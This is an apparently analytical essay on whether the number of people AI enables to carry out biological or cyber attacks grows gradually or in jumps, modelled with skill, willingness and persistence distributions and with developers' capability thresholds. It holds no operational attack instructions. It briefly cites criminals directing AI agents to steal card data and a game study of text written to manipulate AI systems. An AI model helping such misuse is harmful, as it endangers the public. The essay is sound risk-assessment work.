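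Still, most of the evidence suggests that these lines were drawn for administrative convenience and do not mark known jumps in risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI's threshold for novices could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. In a population of ten million novices, that is the difference between 1,000 people and ten million. The threshold's wording has barely changed since. The thresholds for cyberattacks are similarly imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, reports that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help. It also leaves open how to weigh a little help for a whole population of novices against help that lets a single attacker cause enormous harm.

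The way companies use capability thresholds also suggests that they don't expect risk to rise in a single sudden jump. OpenAI has treated models as being over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. That is sensible caution, but it means that a recorded crossing shows only when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, and novices may become able to attack later or not at all. Google has added a lower "tracked" level for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, and Microsoft's cyber policy has four levels, from low to critical. Companies would have less use for these intermediate levels if they expected a single jump.

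Karnofsky described the companies as making educated guesses about tripwires and refining them, and noted that they had published the tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. He never presented the tripwires as findings about how risk grows. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later essay on the origins of these policies, he recalls that one goal was to make developers work on safeguards with urgency. A company needs a definite trigger to create that urgency whether or not risk jumps, just as a road needs a speed limit even though driving doesn't suddenly become deadly at a particular speed.

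Karnofsky also looked specifically for threats that could do enormous damage even after society had begun to respond. This mostly excludes fraud, because early cases would prompt banks to spend more on detecting it. Thresholds chosen this way cover the attacks for which early incidents are least useful as a warning, and they provide little evidence about how misuse in general will grow.

Thresholds for AI that acts alone are more likely to mark a real jump in risk. Novices who use AI as an adviser still have to do some of the work themselves, and some will do it better than others, but if the system needs no human, those differences in skill no longer matter. OpenAI's highest biological tier includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum reports general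 agreement among its members that full automation is a "critical capability leap".

### Money, access and the risk of getting caught

Even then, attackers would differ in how much money they have, whether they can get any materials they need, how well they avoid detection, and whether they keep going when something fails. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons assumes a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities, even though the AI takes the place of the leading specialist.

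This is the best reply to the replacement argument, but some of these obstacles make a jump smaller without making it more gradual. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and 95 have infinite thresholds because they lack something AI will never supply, such as fissile material. When AI replaces the missing knowledge, the other five still become capable at the same time.

An obstacle makes risk rise gradually only if the obstacle itself weakens gradually. Cost can be such an obstacle. If the computing power for an AI-run attack costs 100,000 dollars at first, 10,000 dollars a year later and 1,000 dollars the year after that, attackers with the largest budgets will be able to carry it out first and those with smaller budgets later, much as farmers bought reapers when the machines became profitable on smaller farms. Risk would then rise over years, at a rate that depends on how fast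 the price falls, even though the AI had replaced everyone's skill on the first day.

The reply is weaker for hacking than for biology. A hacker needs no dangerous materials, and AI may also supply some of the other qualities an attacker lacks. OpenAI's middle tier for cyberattacks includes the ability to run long, stealthy campaigns and avoid discovery, and a model that works unattended for hours supplies a kind of persistence that many people don't have. In biology, until machines can do the laboratory work, a novice with a perfect adviser still has to obtain materials and handle them competently without attracting attention.

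## The case that willingness and persistence matter more than skill

The gradual and steep views disagree about how personal thresholds are distributed. On a third view, *N*, the number of people who would attack if they could, matters more. Many people can already do serious harm and never try, and many who do try soon give up. The missing skill that AI supplies therefore goes mostly to people who will never use it, and total risk depends on how many people are willing to attack and how long they would keep trying. Biosecurity specialists and cybercrime researchers have each argued parts of this view for their own field.

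### Why biological attacks are rare

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon.

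How much evidence this record provides about willingness depends on how many of those biologists could have carried out an attack. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two specialists' estimates of how many Americans have the skill and laboratory access to misuse a virus's genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with industry included. The other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice prolonged unauthorised work.

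*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts the US homicide rate at five to eight per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a group of 50 people would commit one homicide every 250 to 400 years, and a group of 10,000 would commit one every year or two. Decades with almost no biological attacks are therefore weak evidence about willingness if only 50 people were able to attack, but much stronger evidence if 10,000 were.

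Even people who want to cause harm have reasons not to choose biological weapons. Olvera argues that they weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each option, and that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or aim it, and vaccinating their own side would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI can help with planning and logistics for many kinds of attack, so it doesn't necessarily change which weapon a would-be attacker prefers. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person.

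This argument works only while AI helps with other kinds of attack about as much as with biological ones. If one attack takes two months to prepare and another takes 24, halving both still leaves the first much quicker. If AI shortened only the second, to three months, the first would be only one month quicker. Olvera accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the competence a biological attack requires, and that pathogens targeting ancestry or sex would attract some attackers if they ever became feasible.

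A few people may also want what other weapons can't provide. Righetti's examples include doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists who would welcome a much smaller human population. Someone acting alone may have few allies to protect from the weapon. Olvera's reasoning is persuasive for most other would-be attackers, but it concerns their choice of weapon, not the total amount of misuse. A person who chooses a bomb over a virus may still use AI to plan the bombing.

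Righetti estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million people with laboratory doctorates in biology would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon, compared with 0.03 in a million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He gives biologists the higher rate because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Schneier, by contrast, suggests that long training filters out people who mean harm, which would lower the rate among biologists.

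If Righetti is right, the graduates just below the experts in skill are less dangerous as a group than you would expect from their number. By his count, about 20 million of these graduates and 150,000 biologists have the money for an attempt, a ratio of more than 130 to one. Among those willing to try, the ratio is only about 13 to one.

Both rates are very uncertain, with ranges spanning a factor of 100. Public records also miss plots that people abandon or that police stop quietly. These records show about one American incident involving the poison ricin every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

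### Stolen passwords and old exploits

Cybercrime is common, so many people are evidently willing to commit it. The limit may be how much work they are willing to do or have time for. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, illustrates this with the 2016 Uber breach. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked logins, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations they could now enter by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came top. They had time to use only one other login before they were arrested. Sanabria concludes that there were too many easy targets and not enough attackers.

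The two men's lack of skill didn't stop them, because they could pay for the one piece of programming they needed, but they ran out of time. The case therefore supports the view that skill was not the main limit. It is not very reassuring about AI, though, because AI can supply labour as well as skill. An AI agent that worked through the list by itself could have multiplied the damage without any new attackers.

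Attackers also leave methods unused when they do have time. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and security standards often assume that attackers will sooner or later exploit every serious flaw. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, proposed instead that criminals who attack computers in bulk avoid unnecessary work. They build a new exploit only when

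*n* · *r* − *c* > *V*,

where *n* is the number of computers the new exploit would work on, *r* is the revenue from each, *c* is the cost of the exploit, and *V* is what the attacker can still expect to earn from the old ones.

If an old exploit still works on 50,000 computers and earns a dollar from each, it brings in 50,000 dollars. A new one that works on 60,000 computers but costs 20,000 dollars to build would bring in only 40,000 dollars after that cost, so the attacker keeps using the old one. The new exploit becomes worth building only when software updates mean the old one works on fewer than 40,000 computers.

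Allodi and Massacci tested the idea on records from more than a million computers running software from the security company Symantec. An exploit typically lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) developed the theory further with data from the same source. Two attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases.

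If attackers behave this way, a more capable AI model may not raise risk as soon as it comes out. Criminals may ignore the new methods it offers until defenders have blocked the old ones, in which case attacks would change as defenders update software rather than as new models come out. Aggregate risk would then grow more smoothly, even if the model had enabled thousands of people to use the new methods on the same day.

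However, this delay depends on new exploits being expensive, and AI can make them cheap. In the example, cutting the cost from 20,000 dollars to 1,000 would leave 59,000 dollars, and the attacker would switch immediately. Allodi and colleagues treat the attacker who exploits everything as a special case in which a new exploit costs nothing. Their data include a small example of this. Attackers almost always used one exploit in bulk for each version of a program. The clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit cost almost nothing because the code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other.

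The evidence is also limited because Symantec's records date from 2013 or earlier and provide little information about what Allodi and Massacci call "dedicated" attackers, who want to break into one particular system and may build whatever they need to do it. A shortage of skill could also explain the pattern, if only a handful of people could write working exploits. Allodi and colleagues think the competitive underground markets in such tools make this unlikely, but they could not rule it out. If this explanation is correct, the long use of old exploits is evidence that skill matters, and AI that writes exploits would remove the shortage.

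Early experience with chatbots also suggested that a lack of skill was not always what held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write the messages used in phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving away passwords or money. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, which suggests that writing the messages had not been the hard part. An industry group reported a sudden fall in phishing that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains.

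Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. They also acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt it. The low number of AI-enabled attacks in 2023 is weak evidence about later systems, since attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in autumn 2026.

### How long would-be attackers keep trying

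Making a biological weapon takes sustained effort, so a person's threshold depends partly on patience. Someone who would give up after four months won't finish a project that takes a year, but may finish it if AI shortens it to three months. Righetti estimates how many of the people who put in one month of effort would last longer, and compares his estimates with the median answers from a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records.

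| Months of effort | Share who last that long, Righetti's curve | Share who last that long, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 35% |
| 6 | 16% | 15% |
| 12 | 8% | 5% |
| 24 | 4% | 1% |

Righetti's curve is a power law in which the share of people who last at least *t* months is about 1/*t*. Halving the effort an attack takes therefore doubles the number of people who would complete it, whatever the starting point, while a model that cut the effort by a tenth would add only about 11 per cent. This smooths the rise in risk. Even if AI gave everyone the same skill, people would still become able to complete an attack at different times, because they differ in how soon they give up.

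A large enough cut in the time required would still enlarge the pool sharply. Reducing the work from 24 months to three multiplies the pool by eight on Righetti's curve and by 35 on the survey's figures. The survey's result depends heavily on its estimate that 1 per cent would last two years. If 2 per cent would, the pool would grow about 17-fold. Righetti's range for how steeply the curve falls implies growth of anywhere from about threefold to 25-fold.

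Even if the number of people who would finish doubles steadily, most of them are added late. Among 100 people who put in the first month, cutting the work from 24 months to 12 adds four who would finish, while cutting it from six months to three adds 16. Both cuts double the number who would finish, but the second adds four times as many people.

The curve is based on little evidence. Righetti drew on 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons, 14 plots by lone attackers who mostly used explosives, and studies of how terrorists prepare. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. Many of the plots ended in arrest, so the plotters might have persisted longer if they had not been caught. But people who lose interest after a few weeks seldom come to anyone's attention, so the recorded plots overstate how long would-be attackers in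 general persist. Righetti also applies the same curve to experts and novices, though he suspects that people who expect to succeed would try for longer.

Shortening the work helps impatient people most, as an example from Righetti shows. Ten people are willing to spend one month on a weapon, and two of them would spend three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, while three months allow three attempts and, he assumes, a 50 per cent chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets people fit three attempts into one month, all ten have a 50 per cent chance, and the expected number rises to 5. The entire increase comes from the eight impatient people, who still spend only one month.

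Without such help, most novices who succeeded would be unusually patient. Assuming a working laboratory and no police interference, the median respondent in the survey gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of making a known virus with three months' effort, 3.5 per cent with six months and 7 per cent with a year. Righetti combines these chances with how many people would keep trying for each length of time, and finds that the few who would persist for at least a year account for 63 per cent of expected successes.

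He infers that novice success will not rise much unless AI helps people who would otherwise quit after three to six months. His figures support this. He estimates that about one in 100 of these graduates would currently succeed. If AI doubled the chances of only those who last a year, the total would rise to about 1.6 in 100. Even if AI guaranteed their success, the total could not go much above eight in 100, because on his curve only eight in 100 last that long. In the dangerous scenario he models, 11 in 100 succeed, which is possible only if AI also helps people who quit sooner.

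AI could therefore improve for years without helping many more novices succeed, as long as the work still took most of a year. The number of successful novices would rise more once the work took only a few months.

### Whether easier attacks attract new people

The case for willingness as the main limit is weakest if willingness depends on how hard an attack is, and Righetti thinks it probably does. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20 per cent chance. He therefore doubles the share of graduates who would try in his scenario with much more capable AI.

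The two effects multiply. If 11 times as many graduates can make a virus and each is twice as likely to try, 22 times as many able graduates will try. The doubling is Righetti's plausible guess, not a measurement. But holding *N* fixed is also a guess, and probably too low.

A second possibility is that many people are already willing to attack and lack only the means. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will sooner or later kill millions if AI makes it easy. The good record of trained biologists can't rule this out, because it is weak evidence of how people without that training would behave.

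Such people do exist in cybercrime. Sanabria describes criminals who used Cairn, an open-source program that directs AI models towards a goal the user sets. Some typed little more than "fetch credit cards", and they secured their own copies of the program so poorly that researchers could watch them work. About 90 per cent of their attacks failed, but each success cost only about 50 dollars. Some of them may have committed other crimes before, but they were already willing to hack, and AI supplied nearly all the skill.

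Having a working method doesn't mean someone will use it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another with text designed to manipulate an AI system, and found that most players who reused attacks they had received were already active attackers. People should be more reluctant to join in real crime than in a game because they risk prison, although they can also make money from it.

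Willingness can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people inspired by a group but not connected to one committed about half of them. If a similar wave coincided with the release of a stronger model, the number of attacks would jump, and an observer could easily mistake a change in *N* for an effect of the model's capability.

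## Which distributions of skill give a steep curve

If the number of willing attackers stays fixed, whether risk jumps depends both on how skill varies among them and on how quickly AI lowers the skill that an attack requires.

Write *r*(*c*) for the required skill at AI capability *c*. When capability rises slightly, the newly able attackers are those whose skill lies between the old requirement and the new one. Let *g*(*x*) be the density of skill at level *x*, which is the share of would-be attackers per point of skill. Let *v*(*c*) be the speed at which the requirement falls, in points of skill per unit of capability (in calculus, minus the derivative of *r*). The slope of the curve of able attackers is then

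*N* · *g*(*r*(*c*)) · *v*(*c*).

If there are 50 would-be attackers at each point of skill near the requirement, and one unit of capability lowers the requirement by two points, that unit enables 100 people. It would enable 200 if there were twice as many people at each point or if the requirement fell twice as far. A steep curve can therefore come from many attackers having similar skill or from a sudden fall in the requirement.

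The argument that AI replaces skill concerns only *v*. If AI adds to skill, the requirement is *D* − *c* and *v* is always one. If AI replaces skill, *v* is zero until the AI can do the whole job, at which point the requirement drops to zero. Assuming that the requirement falls by the same amount with each new model isolates the effect of the distribution of skill. Experiments with novices and experts are needed to test that assumption.

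A steep curve can come from attackers having similar skill or from a rapid fall in the skill an attack requires, and the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. Hall (2004) reports in *Innovation and Diffusion* that the clothes washer took more than 40 years to spread from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than 10. Under a bell curve, that middle half of households spans about 1.35 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about two thirds of people are within one of the average.) If differences between households explain the spread, the bar to buying a washer took 30 years or more to fall by one standard deviation, and the bar to buying a video recorder took less than eight. But the sales figures can't show whether households differed less in how much they wanted video recorders or whether the machines became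 affordable faster. A count of AI-assisted attacks over time would have the same limitation.

The skill requirement can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a published laboratory method or a leaked hacking tool. Attributing the whole fall to AI would then overestimate its effect. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls a similar case in which rising wages only partly explain why the mechanical reaper spread to smaller farms. Cyrus McCormick's 1834 design had also improved substantially, as his 1845 patent recorded, so attributing every new buyer to wages would overestimate their effect.

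### How wide a bell curve has to be

In Hall's account of inventions, a bell curve of expected benefits and a falling cost produce an S-curve of adoption. Adoption rises slowly only if the cost also falls slowly. If the price halves overnight, everyone who would buy at the lower price can do so immediately, even if expected benefits vary smoothly among buyers.

For attackers, the equivalent condition depends on how far one model lowers the skill requirement relative to the spread of skill. A model enables the largest share of people when the range of skill it covers is centred on the average, where the bell curve is highest. If the standard deviation is five times the width of that range, the range extends a tenth of a standard deviation to either side of the average and includes about 8 per cent of people.

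| Standard deviation of skill, in increments | Largest share one model can enable | Models needed to go from 1% able to 99% able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 47 |
| 5 | 8% | 23 |
| 2 | 20% | 9 |
| 1 | 38% | 5 |
| ½ | 68% | 2 to 3 |
| ¼ | 95% | 1 to 2 |

On these figures, the premise that attackers differ "widely" means that the standard deviation of their skill must be at least about four increments to keep every model below 10 per cent of the population.

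In the bottom row, luck also matters, even with the same people and the same pace of progress. If a release happens to lower the skill requirement exactly to the average, that model enables half the population and the next one enables the other half. If a release instead takes the requirement from above the average to below it, that single model enables 95 per cent.

The same calculation gives the effect of withholding models. If skill has a standard deviation of five increments, and a developer keeps three models private and publishes the fourth, the largest share of attackers that a release can enable rises from 8 to 31 per cent.

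Some people will stay unable to attack because they lack something AI can't supply, which puts a ceiling on the share of people AI can enable. Electric motors reached a similar ceiling in American factories. By Hall's figures, they provided about 4 per cent of mechanical power in 1898 and levelled off at around 90 per cent about four decades later, presumably because other machines suited some specialised uses better. A ceiling reduces the number of people each model enables, but it doesn't change the growth factor if it excludes the same proportion of people at every level of skill.

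### At the top of the bell curve

At the bottom of an S-curve, the number of people able to carry out an attack can double with each new model, even though each model adds few people. A population of one million with normally distributed skill shows how growth changes further up the curve, as the skill requirement falls by one standard deviation at a time.

| Required skill, in standard deviations above average | Able people | Newly able | Growth factor |
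|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | – |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,318 | 43 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 21,400 | 17 |
| 1 | 158,700 | 135,900 | 7 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 341,300 | 3 |

The growth factor falls with each row of the table, while the number of newly able people rises. This is because a bell curve thins out faster and faster far from the average, so the people just below a very high bar greatly outnumber those above it. When the bar is nearer the average, more people are just below it, but more are also already above it, so the proportional increase is smaller.

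Smaller increments still leave steep growth. Splitting the first step into four would replace one 43-fold rise with four rises of about 2.6-fold each. If the requirement is four standard deviations above the average, each model could lower it by only about a twenty-third of a standard deviation to keep growth to 20 per cent per model.

It is also hard to tell early on how large the number of able attackers will become. Hall describes work by the marketing researchers Golder and Tellis on when sales of a new product "take off". One way to define takeoff is the point at which adoption is accelerating most. Under a bell curve, that point comes when about 15 per cent of potential buyers have already bought. The equivalent signal in attacks would come when roughly one in six would-be attackers was already able.

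Estimates for the far end of the curve are also sensitive to small errors. If the true standard deviation is a tenth larger than an analyst thinks, about 140 people are above the highest bar in the table, not 32. The same error changes the number above a bar one standard deviation over the average by only about 15 per cent, and doesn't change the number above the average at all. A bell curve might therefore fit data on ordinary practitioners very well and still give a badly wrong number for the people whom the next model will enable first.

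### Moore's law of mad science

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the dangers of AI, offered a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The line was already in a draft he dated August 2006.

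He was writing about people who build dangerous AI without understanding it, and was thinking more of accidents than attacks. He argued that more computing power lets researchers succeed by brute force with less understanding. His extreme case was evolution, which produced human intelligence through vast trial and error with no understanding. In this picture, computing power takes the place of *c*, and the required understanding falls towards zero as it grows. He didn't work out how many people each point would add.

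IQ scores make the calculation easy because test publishers scale them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15.

| Required IQ falls | Able before, per million | Newly able, per million | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 145 to 144 | 1,350 | 330 | 24% |
| From 130 to 129 | 22,750 | 3,850 | 17% |
| From 100 to 99 | 500,000 | 26,600 | 5% |

When the requirement falls at a steady rate, the pool's percentage growth keeps slowing, but the number of people added with each point keeps rising until the requirement reaches the average. Extrapolating from either the first percentage or the first number therefore gives the wrong answer. The pool grows by 24 per cent at the first point. Assuming the same growth for the next 14 points gives a 26-fold increase by the time the requirement reaches 130, but the true increase is 17-fold. Assuming instead that every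 point adds 330 people per million, as the first does, gives a total increase of about 4,900 per million, but the true figure is 21,400.

This is only an illustration, because the 18 months and the single point come from a quip and no attack has a known minimum IQ. People with high scores may still lack materials, laboratory practice or the patience to finish, and those with average scores can become very good at something they have practised for years.

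### Power laws

A bell curve has most people near the middle. A different shape, the power law, has most people at the bottom and a long, thin line of increasingly skilled people above them. If the least skilled person has skill *m*, the share of people with skill *x* or more is

(*m* / *x*)^*a*,

where the exponent *a* sets how quickly high skill becomes rare. Each time the requirement halves, the number of able people grows by the same factor, 2^*a*. Righetti's curve for persistence is a power law with an exponent of about 1.

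Take a million people, a minimum skill of 1 and an exponent of 2, so that each halving quadruples the pool.

| Required skill | Able people | Newly able |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 244 | – |
| 32 | 977 | 733 |
| 16 | 3,906 | 2,929 |
| 8 | 15,625 | 11,719 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 46,875 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 187,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

Under a power law, the last model's record is an excellent guide to the next one's until the skill requirement falls to the level of the least skilled person. The final halving of the requirement enables three quarters of the population, and the next enables nobody new. Under a bell curve, the number of newly able people peaks when the requirement reaches the average and then declines, so the second half of the population becomes able as gradually as the first. A power law has no such slowing because the least skilled are the largest group.

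The steady growth also depends on AI reducing the requirement by a constant proportion. Suppose instead that the requirement starts at 64 points and each model lowers it by eight. The first model then raises the number of able people by 31 per cent and the second by 36 per cent. The sixth more than doubles the number, the seventh quadruples it, and the eighth takes the requirement to zero and enables the remaining 984,000 people. Growth speeds up, even though the distribution and the size of each reduction stay the same, because eight points are a larger share of the remaining requirement each time.

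It is hard to say which pattern AI would follow. If each new model took over half of the attacker's remaining work, the skill requirement would halve each time. If models instead took over a fixed list of tasks one by one, such as writing code and then translating messages, the requirement would fall in steps, and the last tasks on the list would matter most.

### Experts, novices and nobody in between

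The distribution most likely to produce a jump has a small group of experts and a large group of novices with similar skill levels, separated by a gap. Suppose there are 100 experts with an average skill of 90 and 9,900 novices with an average of 20. Skill in each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and each new model lowers the required skill by 10.

| Required skill | Able attackers | Growth factor |
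|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – |
| 90 | 50 | – |
| 80 | 100 | 2 |
| 70, 60, 50 and 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 | 104 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 5,050 | 49 |
| 10 | 9,996 | 2 |

Once all the experts can carry out an attack, the next four models enable no one else. The fifth adds four people and the sixth adds nearly 5,000, even though AI improves at the same rate throughout. Before that jump, an observer would have had years of accurate evidence that better models don't increase the number of attackers, but it wouldn't have helped them predict the jump.

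Such a population satisfies the premise that attackers differ widely, which shows that the premise is too loose. If the two groups are equal in size, the standard deviation of the whole population is about 35 points, or three and a half increments. No model could enable more than 11 per cent of people if skill followed a single bell curve of that width, but with two groups, a model whose increment straddles the novices' average enables 45 per cent. The highest density of people anywhere on the scale limits how steep the curve can be, and a standard deviation calculated across a gap is a poor guide to that density.

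How likely the gap is depends on the attack. Formal training sorts people into levels, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory may be far less skilled than someone who has. But students, technicians, hobbyists and people who left the field fill much of the gap between them. Each of these groups makes the plateau less flat and the jump smaller. A gap seems especially unlikely in hacking, where people teach themselves and use one another's tools.

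The adoption curve for a mixture of groups can be much more gradual than the curves for the groups themselves. The economist Zvi Griliches drew separate curves for the spread of hybrid corn in different American states, and each rose fairly quickly once suitable seed was available. David points out that a single curve for all the states would have been far more protracted. He then asks why the analysis should stop at states, since farms also differed within each state and within each county.

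A worldwide count of AI-assisted crime could likewise rise smoothly even while particular kinds of attack, or attacks by particular groups of criminals, jump. The smooth total would be somewhat reassuring to an insurer who covers all of them, but of little help to a hospital facing the one kind of attack that had just become easy.

### Gradual in which sense

Each of these distributions gives a steep curve by at least one measure. To compare them, suppose there are 10,000 would-be attackers, the first incidents come when 10 of them are able to attack, and large harm begins when 1,000 are. The largest number of people enabled by one model is the number it would enable if its increment fell in the worst possible place.

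| Distribution of skill | Most people one model can enable | Growth factor per model after 10 are able | Models between 10 able attackers and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 5 increments | 800 | 1.9, then falling | 9 |
| Bell curve, 1 increment | 3,800 | 18, then falling | 2 |
| Bell curve, ¼ increment | 9,500 | About 800 | Less than 1 |
| Power law, requirement halving each time | 7,500 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
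| The 100 experts and 9,900 novices | 9,000 | About 10, then 1, then about 50 | 7 |

If "gradual" means that each model adds few new attackers, only the wide bell curve is gradual, and even there one model can add 800. A power law also adds few people at first, but it adds most of its population at the end.

No shape in the table is gradual at the start, if "gradual" means a growth factor close to one. Even under the wide bell curve, the number of able attackers nearly doubles with the first model after the tenth person becomes able. A low growth factor mostly shows that a requirement has already fallen a long way. If half of all would-be offenders can already commit a crime, as may be true of simple frauds, no future model can more than double their number. Every shape allows fast growth when hardly anyone can commit the crime yet, as with biological attacks that cause mass casualties. In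 the population with two groups, the growth factor is exactly one for four models, the lowest in the table, just before that population's largest jump.

The distributions rank differently by how much time they leave to act. Under the wide bell curve, large harm comes nine models after the first incidents, or a little over two years if a new model arrives every three months. The gap is seven models for the population of experts and novices and three or four for a power law. Under the narrowest bell curve, risk can go from the first incidents to large harm within a single release. If one successful attack would be a catastrophe, even 10 able attackers are too many, and the interval in the table offers no protection.

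But seven models' warning is less useful when the number of attacks is flat than when it is rising. Attacks by the 100 experts show that AI can help with the crime, and a careful government could use the warning period to prepare for everyone else. However, the number of attacks would stay flat for most of that period, so a government that spends money only in response to rising figures would have no reason to act until it was over.

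### Measuring skill in units of AI capability

A bell curve of skill is "five increments wide" only after skill is converted into AI capability using the skill requirement, *r*(*c*). Where the requirement falls at a constant rate as capability rises, the spread of personal thresholds is the spread of skill divided by that rate.

Suppose would-be attackers take an exam that measures exactly the skill the attack needs, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each new model lowers the required score by three points, no single model newly enables more than 8 per cent of them. If each lowers it by 15 points, the limit is 38 per cent, and if each lowers it by 60 points, the limit is 95 per cent. The same wide spread of scores can therefore produce either a gradual rise or a jump, depending on how far each model lowers the required score.

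Skill, like capability, has no natural unit. Skills of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are bunched toward the bottom of a linear scale but evenly spaced on a logarithmic one. Whether skill follows a bell curve or a power law therefore has no bearing on risk unless we also specify how AI lowers the skill requirement on the same scale. Even a gap between experts and novices may not show up in the risk curve. There is no plateau if one model covers the whole gap, and no jump if AI progresses very slowly through a range where many people's skills lie.

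Yudkowsky argued that human differences may be small on the scale that matters. He wrote that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale that includes every possible mind, though people tend to treat them as opposite ends of the range of intelligence. AI creeping steadily up that scale would look stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range in perhaps a month. He doubted that exact story, mainly because he didn't expect self-improving AI to creep along steadily.

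If he is right about the scale, the difference between a novice and a world-leading specialist could be less than one increment, and the bottom rows of the bell-curve table would apply. Chess is evidence against generalising from his picture. Programs were beating amateurs in the 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997, so the human range was many increments wide. A program that plays alone also differs from an assistant that makes up for what its user lacks, so we can't infer the width for any particular attack from either case.

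Degrees are a worse measure than exam scores because they mostly record how long someone has studied. How much AI would have to improve to make up for the several years between an undergraduate degree and a doctorate depends on what those years contribute to an attack. It may not have to improve at all if they contribute factual knowledge that a model can supply, but several generations of models may not be enough if they contribute practice in handling living cells. A degree also doesn't show who can do a particular task, as the roughly hundredfold disagreement between Olvera's two specialists illustrates.

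Researchers could avoid the conversion by measuring thresholds directly. They could give people of varied skill the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, repeat the test on a new group with each model release, and record who succeeds, much as toxicologists test different doses on different groups. The results would be measured in releases, the unit needed for the argument. A trial with one model gives only one point on the curve, however many people take part.

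## When a single successful attacker is enough

The case for a gradual rise depends on harm adding up across many attacks, as losses from fraud do. This doesn't hold for an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, because one successful attack is already a catastrophe.

Many harms fall between the two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites research that found that casualties from terrorism and war follow a power law, with many small attacks and a few enormous ones. In chemical and biological terrorism, an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. The larger attacks therefore cause about three times as many deaths in total, and the long-run death toll depends mostly on whether the few largest attacks happen.

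### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each able attacker has a probability *p* of succeeding in a given year, whatever the others do. One attacker fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* · *F*(*c*) of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself that many times. When *p* is small, the result is very close to exp(−*N* · *F*(*c*) · *p*). The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

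1 − exp(−*N* · *F*(*c*) · *p*).

The product *N* · *F*(*c*) · *p* is the expected number of successes in a year. Models of rare events often use this formula. *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, for example, uses it to calculate the chance that a dormant global risk becomes active within a set period.

With 1,000 willing people and a 1 per cent chance of success each year, the formula gives these figures:

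| Share able to attack | Able people | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |

The first ten or so people able to attack each add nearly one percentage point to the chance that at least one succeeds. Each further attacker adds less, because it is increasingly likely that someone else has already succeeded. Enabling the less capable half of would-be attackers adds less than one point in total. Most of the risk is already present once the most capable tenth can attack.

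Each attacker's chance of success matters as much as the number of able attackers. If each had a 10 per cent chance a year, ten of them would create a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe that year. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, all 1,000 together would create only a 1 per cent chance.

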